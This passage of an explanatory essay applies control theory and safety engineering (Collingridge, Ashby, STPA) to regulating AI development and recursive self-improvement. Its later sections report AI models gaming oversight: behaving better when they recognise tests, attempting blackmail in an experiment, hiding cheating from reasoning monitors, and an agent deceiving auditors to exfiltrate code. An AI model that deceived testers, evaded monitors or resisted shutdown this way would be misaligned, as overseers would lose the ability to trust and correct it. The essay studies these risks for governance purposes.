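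These omissions make the limit less alarming, but another makes it more alarming. A feedback loop adjusts in response to errors, so it suits problems that cause many small harms, such as fraud. It may not help if the first serious error is a catastrophe that leaves nothing to correct.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

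In Collingridge's dilemma, regulators can't detect a technology's harms well at first (a poor sensor), and by the time they can, they have little power to change it (a weak actuator). The delay limit differs because it assumes that intervention is equally effective at any time and that the problem is outdated information. Under Collingridge's dilemma, a government could have perfect, instant information about a harm and still act too late.

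In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) similarly warns that governance may respond too slowly to shape AI's development before it becomes locked in. He wants governments to steer investment and infrastructure early instead of adding rules after deployment. He does not test his conceptual framework, but spending on AI gives it some support. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to deals for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with many commitments lasting for years.

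AI models are less entrenched than cars were. Companies replace models within months, so a regulator that misses one generation can apply a rule to the next. But data centres persist, as do the businesses that have reorganised around AI and any model whose weights a developer has published.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For AI, that favours releasing a model through a company's own servers before publishing its weights, and keeping staff who can run a hospital or power grid if the AI has to be switched off. Waiting to publish weights delays their benefits to researchers and smaller firms, and idle backup capacity is expensive.

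### Measuring the time to build and the time to check

*Who Can Say No?* contains a practical proposal for detecting when oversight is falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company and government involved in AI to publish its answers to three questions:

1. Which person in the organisation has the power to stop a system, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have when they object?
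3. What will the organisation do if AI systems produce their successors too quickly for people to review them?

To help answer the third question, each developer would publish, for every new generation of frontier model, the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release and the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review with contents fixed beforehand. The developer would also publish a rule for what must be finished before its next major step.

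The paper calls unfinished checks "review debt". Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and each review takes one team six months. After two years, the company has finished six models and the team has reviewed three. A second team would stop the queue from growing, but each review would still end two months after the next model was finished. Hiring more reviewers can increase the number of reviews without making each one faster, and feedback depends on how soon a review is finished.

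The two numbers would be easy to misuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a quick review may be excellent and a slow one inadequate, and that checking need not, in principle, take less time than training. They also expect companies to manipulate the figures, so they want an independent supervisor to measure both times. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review and disclose that they have an interest in its adoption.

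Publishing the numbers would improve only the sensor. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and present publication as a first step that one company can take alone. Contracts, and eventually laws, would then give someone outside the company the power to stop it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The analysis so far assumes a fixed growth rate. The rate could rise if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. Such positive feedback does not always lead to runaway growth. In a concert hall, a microphone always picks up some sound from the loudspeakers, but the howl starts only when each pass round the loop returns a louder sound than the last.

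In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the equivalent condition for AI. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Greater efficiency may make further improvements harder to find, because researchers have already made the easy ones, but it also produces more capable models, which can do more of the research.

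The combined effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in the yearly amount of new improvement when efficiency rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop sustains itself, and growth accelerates even without more researchers or computing power. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7% if the elasticity is 1.1, and lowers it by about 7% if the elasticity is 0.9. In the second case, progress slows unless companies keep adding researchers and computing power.

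Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate where AI is now. They assume that a 1% increase in research effort eventually gives a 1% increase in efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. A 1% increase in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make research 1% more productive, or about 15% per point. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9% and rising. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while a self-sustaining loop would need it to be about 7 times as productive.

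The estimate relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. Anthropic has reported that its staff are roughly four times as productive with AI, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code may not mean more discoveries. In a METR survey, technical workers put the gain from AI at only 1.4 to 2 times. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. None of these figures measures how much extra research each further point of capability brings, which is what the condition requires.

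A second method in the paper suggests a weaker loop. It multiplies a quality factor, estimated at 0.15 to 0.3, by the share of research spending used to run AI models. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the share but think it is still low. It may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

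Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, perhaps because experiments need scarce chips. The project would go only about 3.6 times as fast, and even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would go no more than five times as fast. Acceleration might also stay narrow if models became much better at optimising AI research but improved more slowly at other work.

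A regulator could not detect a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI just by watching for rapid progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number like an epidemic's. The number measures how much one improvement helps research on the next generation of models, relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation to the next. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, if companies spend enough, and it can be slow at first when the number is above 1.

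In Burtsev's model, two companies can also have a self-sustaining loop together when neither has one alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Together they have a number of 1.1, but an inspector who assessed each company separately would miss the loop. This result also complicates Gan's finding that immediate publication would remove the incentive to race, because shared discoveries could strengthen the loop.

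Delay has the opposite effect in positive feedback, where it slows growth. In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between an improvement and its use in building a successor, a small advantage takes at least 23 months to double. Amodei's recommended wait of up to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research would raise that to about 34 months, and the 14 days Anthropic adopted would raise it to about 25. Neither wait would bring the reproduction number below 1, so the loop would still sustain itself, but regulators would have more time to respond.

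Faster growth leaves regulators less time to respond. In the simple model, if doubling times fell from four months to two, the longest delay at which regulators could still steer the technology would fall from 5.8 months to 2.9. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to give earlier warning by publishing how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

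## Can the control methods of safety engineering be applied to AI companies and regulators?

Even a regulator that reacts quickly needs a suitable response to each problem and a way to see what is happening inside the companies it oversees. Control theorists and safety engineers have worked on both for decades, mostly with machines, factories and aircraft.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out his law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

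Suppose 100 kinds of disturbance can upset a system, and giving the same response to any two of them leads to two different outcomes. A regulator with only 10 responses must use at least one of them for 10 or more disturbances, so at least 10 different outcomes remain. If only one outcome is acceptable, each response can achieve it for at most one disturbance, so at least 90 of the 100 disturbances lead to unacceptable outcomes.

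A government can narrow this gap by adding responses. Ten specialised regulators with 10 different responses each could deal with all 100 disturbances, as long as each problem reached the right regulator. Automated monitoring can help too, because software can check millions of conversations that human reviewers have no time to read. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that manual oversight may fail at this scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

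The alternative is to reduce the number of disturbances. If a rule kept AI agents off the open internet during tests, nobody would need a response to everything they might do there. *Beyond Normal Accidents* acknowledges that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system. But they can prevent whole classes of accidents by replacing a hazardous material or removing unnecessary links between components.

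A regulator also needs fewer ideas of its own if others supply them. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, an essay on Ashby and AI, describes Ashby's "regulation by veto", in which the regulator only has to tell good proposals from bad ones. A government that didn't know how to design safeguards could reject a company's proposals until the company offered adequate ones, as long as it could recognise them.

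The law is hard to apply to AI quantitatively. The number of disturbances depends on how finely someone divides them, since "cyberattack" could be one kind or a thousand, and nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. The law also assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, but switching off a model often has the same result whatever the model was doing. The law therefore does not prove that humans can't control systems more capable than themselves, although some people suggest it does.

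### Safety as a control problem

Accident investigators have traditionally worked backwards along a chain of events until they reached a part that broke or a person who made a mistake. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that where they stop is largely arbitrary. She gives the example of an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected another beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards the mountains. The pilot had not checked the entry, but his chart gave R as Rozo's code, the computer did not warn him that he had chosen a more distant beacon, and the airline had not told its crews about duplicate codes. An investigation that stopped at the pilot's mistake would have left these other problems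 in place.

Accidents can happen even when no part fails. When NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, its components had worked as their designers intended. The software probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this reasoning to AI benchmarks, which test a model as a component and can't establish that the whole system around it is safe. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal crashes followed.

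Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits. It describes a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below. A legislature sets a regulator's powers, the regulator makes rules for a company, and the company's managers direct the operators of a machine. Information about what is happening travels back up. According to passages quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), the controls operate between adjacent levels.

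Each controller acts on a "process model", its picture of the system it controls. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety limits, rather than by the probability that parts will fail. A competent person with a wrong process model can therefore cause an accident. The OpenAI engineers who saw but misunderstood their agents' network traffic in May 2026 had a wrong process model.

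### One release decision, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this theory to find hazards. Its manual is the *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas. The following invented example applies STPA's four steps to a company deciding whether to sell access to a model that is good at finding software flaws.

1. Identify the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss would be that criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hazard is that the model is on sale while users can bypass its safeguards.
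2. Draw the control structure. The legislature empowers a regulator, the regulator sets testing rules, executives appoint a release committee, and the committee tells engineers when to release or withdraw the model. Test results and reports of misuse travel in the other direction.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are instructions that could lead to a hazard. The handbook's method is to ask the same four questions about every instruction, as in the table.
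4. Find out why someone might give each unsafe instruction, or why people might not carry out a safe one.

| What could be wrong with the instruction? | "Release the model" | "Withdraw the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Hospitals lack a tool for finding their own flaws | Criminals keep using a bypass the company knows about |
| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The model goes on sale with a known bypass | A false alarm cuts off hospitals that depend on the model |
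| It comes at the wrong time | The release comes before outside testers have finished | The withdrawal comes days after the first attack |
| It lasts for the wrong time | A limited trial ends too soon to reveal misuse | Access resumes before anyone has checked the repair |

Suppose the company releases the model before the outside testers have finished. A rival may have just launched a similar product. The committee may assume that the new model resembles its predecessor, which passed. The testers may report to a manager who wants to meet the launch date, and the head of safety may have the power to advise the committee but not to block the release. These causes can combine even if the testers do excellent work and everyone follows the company's procedures. Each cause suggests a remedy, such as sending the testers' report directly to the committee or giving the head of safety a veto.

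### What published analyses have found

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied a hypothetical AI company that uses an untrusted agent for its own research. The danger was that the agent might send secret code out of the company. Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and looked for causes of such a leak that the sketch did not cover.

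The most useful findings concern the company itself. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempt to send code out but delays the shutdown, because managers want to finish an important project and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious code is harmless. A third, more technical problem is that a command to wipe the agent's memory fails, and nobody notices because nothing checks whether it worked.

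This demonstrates the method but doesn't test it. Mylius notes that the sketch was never meant to be complete, and other systematic methods might find the same causes. Nobody had a second team analyse the same company without STPA, so it is unclear how much the method added. The best evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from a Google pilot that Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and knowing about these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot was about keeping online services running, and engineers have far more experience with that than with untrustworthy AI agents.

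*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways the operators of an AI system could lose control of it. They might underestimate its abilities, receive misleading information from it, or react too slowly. They might also relax their precautions after a quiet period because they mistake luck for safety. The list is a set of prompts for safety staff and comes from reasoning about a simple control loop, so it doesn't estimate how often these problems occur.

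Researchers have applied these methods to at least one real public service, though with much simpler software. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city describes the tool in a public register of its algorithms. Eight people from city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups helped map how the tool and its oversight worked. The analysis identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denial of benefits and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. A register or a company's safety report may therefore describe an AI system accurately but omit the ways it harms people.

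STPA begins by identifying the losses to prevent, which is harder for AI than for aircraft. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), engineers have traditionally used the method in areas where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. People agree much less about whether a chatbot's political answers are harmful. Analysts can avoid most of this disagreement by starting with catastrophes such as a large cyberattack, but then they have to predict how an AI model will behave.

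### Is there a usable model of an AI system?

An engineer at a chemical plant can calculate how far extra cooling will lower the pressure in a reactor. AI developers can make some similar predictions. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average error during training falls fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but its specific abilities are harder to predict. OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had reached 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years.

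A company is easier to model, because an inspector can find out who is allowed to stop a release, who receives the test results and whose pay depends on the launch date. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies share many of the faults behind earlier disasters, such as constant rush and safety procedures that have become rituals. Much of what engineers learned from those disasters should therefore apply to AI companies too. But Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself, so their account leaves out the possibility that a model might deceive its testers.

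### Observability and models that recognise tests

In control theory, a system is observable if its measured outputs are enough to work out its internal state. A car's position can't be worked out from its speedometer alone, because two cars that start in different places can show the same speeds all day. A more accurate speedometer would not help to tell them apart. AI developers face the same problem if a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one give the same answers in every test.

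Evaluation awareness makes this more likely. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance. In an Anthropic experiment that year, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail far more often when it had written that the situation seemed real than when it had written that it was probably in a test. This is a good reason to distrust a test that finds no bad behaviour, although it does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour.

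Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses. If it behaved the same way in tests, the chance of 1,000 tests without a failure would be about 1 in 23,000. But if it recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, the chance of no failures would be 37%. If it recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, testing would never reveal the problem.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers also read this text for signs of deception. It can reveal a plan that isn't apparent from the final answer, but it isn't a full record of how the model reached that answer. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that models often used hints about the answers to test questions without mentioning the hints in their reasoning. The same year, OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about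 them.

Reading a model's reasoning will probably become less reliable as models improve, because a model has to write out its steps mainly when a task is too hard to do without them, and better models can do harder tasks without them. Developers can preserve some of the value by not rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its reasoning, though they would lose a way to make that text presentable to customers.

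*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes getting round the problem by observing less, checking an AI agent when it is about to do something irreversible and leaving its reasoning alone. An agent about to release new software, for instance, would need a separate system to confirm that the software had passed its tests. This also reduces the variety at issue in Ashby's law, because an agent may have countless plans but only a few ways to carry them out. The approach works when another system holds the relevant facts and the agent can't get round the checkpoint. It is much less useful against a persuasive lie, for which there is no such test, or against agents as good at finding unguarded routes as OpenAI's were in July.

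### A safe state to return to

If something goes wrong in a factory, the operators can often stop the machinery. A company can likewise switch off a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights are already public.

A company may also be unable to afford the safe state. Barrett and colleagues describe operators who know they should switch a system off but don't because their revenue or an essential service depends on it. Suppose a two-day shutdown costs a company $100 million and a serious breach would cost it $1 billion. The company can expect to save money by shutting down only if it thinks a breach is more than 10% likely. If the breach would do $10 billion of damage to everyone, including the company, a shutdown is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Between 1% and 10%, managers would have a sound financial reason to refuse a shutdown, so a regulator or an independent safety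 officer should be able to order one.

A system far more capable than people might have no safe state. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their method would apply to such a system. They suggest that trying to draw its control structure could at least reveal that nobody can control it, and therefore that nobody should build it. Its designers would need to recognise the lack of control in time.

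### When companies adapt to the controls

Another objection comes from complexity theory, which studies systems whose many parts interact and adjust to one another. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI development is such a system. For example, models learn from text written by earlier models, so errors can accumulate across generations, and a flaw in one widely used model can spread through many services. They criticise the European Union's AI law for defining systemic risk by its actual or "reasonably foreseeable" effects, because such chains of failures are hard to foresee.

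In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) focuses on how companies respond to rules. A company might divide a product into parts that each fall below a legal threshold, move work abroad or pass the risk to its customers. If a rule prevented 60 of 100 monthly incidents in a regulated industry, but 45 of them reappeared where nobody counts them, official figures would show a 60% fall although the real fall would be 15%. Paz explains how harm could move but offers no data to establish how often it does.

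Engineers have faced this difficulty since the early days of cybernetics. *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, lists how to steer something "that reacts to being steered" among the field's original questions. Leveson's theory also allows for this difficulty. She describes how the owners of the chemical plant at Bhopal, India, cut its staff, postponed maintenance and turned off refrigeration in a series of separate decisions, until almost any mistake could have caused the disaster of 1984. The complexity objection is therefore stronger against fixed risk categories than against STPA, if analysts repeat the analysis as a company changes.

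Control engineers have developed two main methods for uncertain or changing systems. In robust control, they design a controller that works across a range of possible conditions. In the earlier example, a country has 100 more AI incidents a month than its regulator will tolerate. If the regulator knows only that each unit of extra strictness prevents between 0.5 and 1.5 incidents, it can add one unit for each excess incident. The next month's total will then be within 50 of the target, wherever the true figure lies in that range.

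In adaptive control, the controller revises its estimates as it goes. Suppose companies find so many loopholes that each unit of strictness prevents only 0.2 incidents. When the regulator applies 100 units, the excess falls from 100 incidents to 80, so the regulator can work out that preventing one incident takes five units. Applying another 400 units then removes the remaining 80, unless the companies find new loopholes.

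Kolt and colleagues want institutions to keep revising their rules as new information arrives, which is close to adaptive control. They note that existing frameworks, including the EU's law, allow for changes without specifying what information should trigger them. They don't think this is necessarily a flaw, because a rule that tries to anticipate everything has its own limits. But a regulator can't adapt well without reliable information. If the companies in the example hid 30 of their 80 excess incidents, the regulator would conclude that each unit of strictness prevented 0.5 incidents. It would then add only two units for each of the 50 incidents it knew about, and 60 excess incidents would remain.

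Regulators therefore need evidence outside the companies' control, from inspectors, employees and victims. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.
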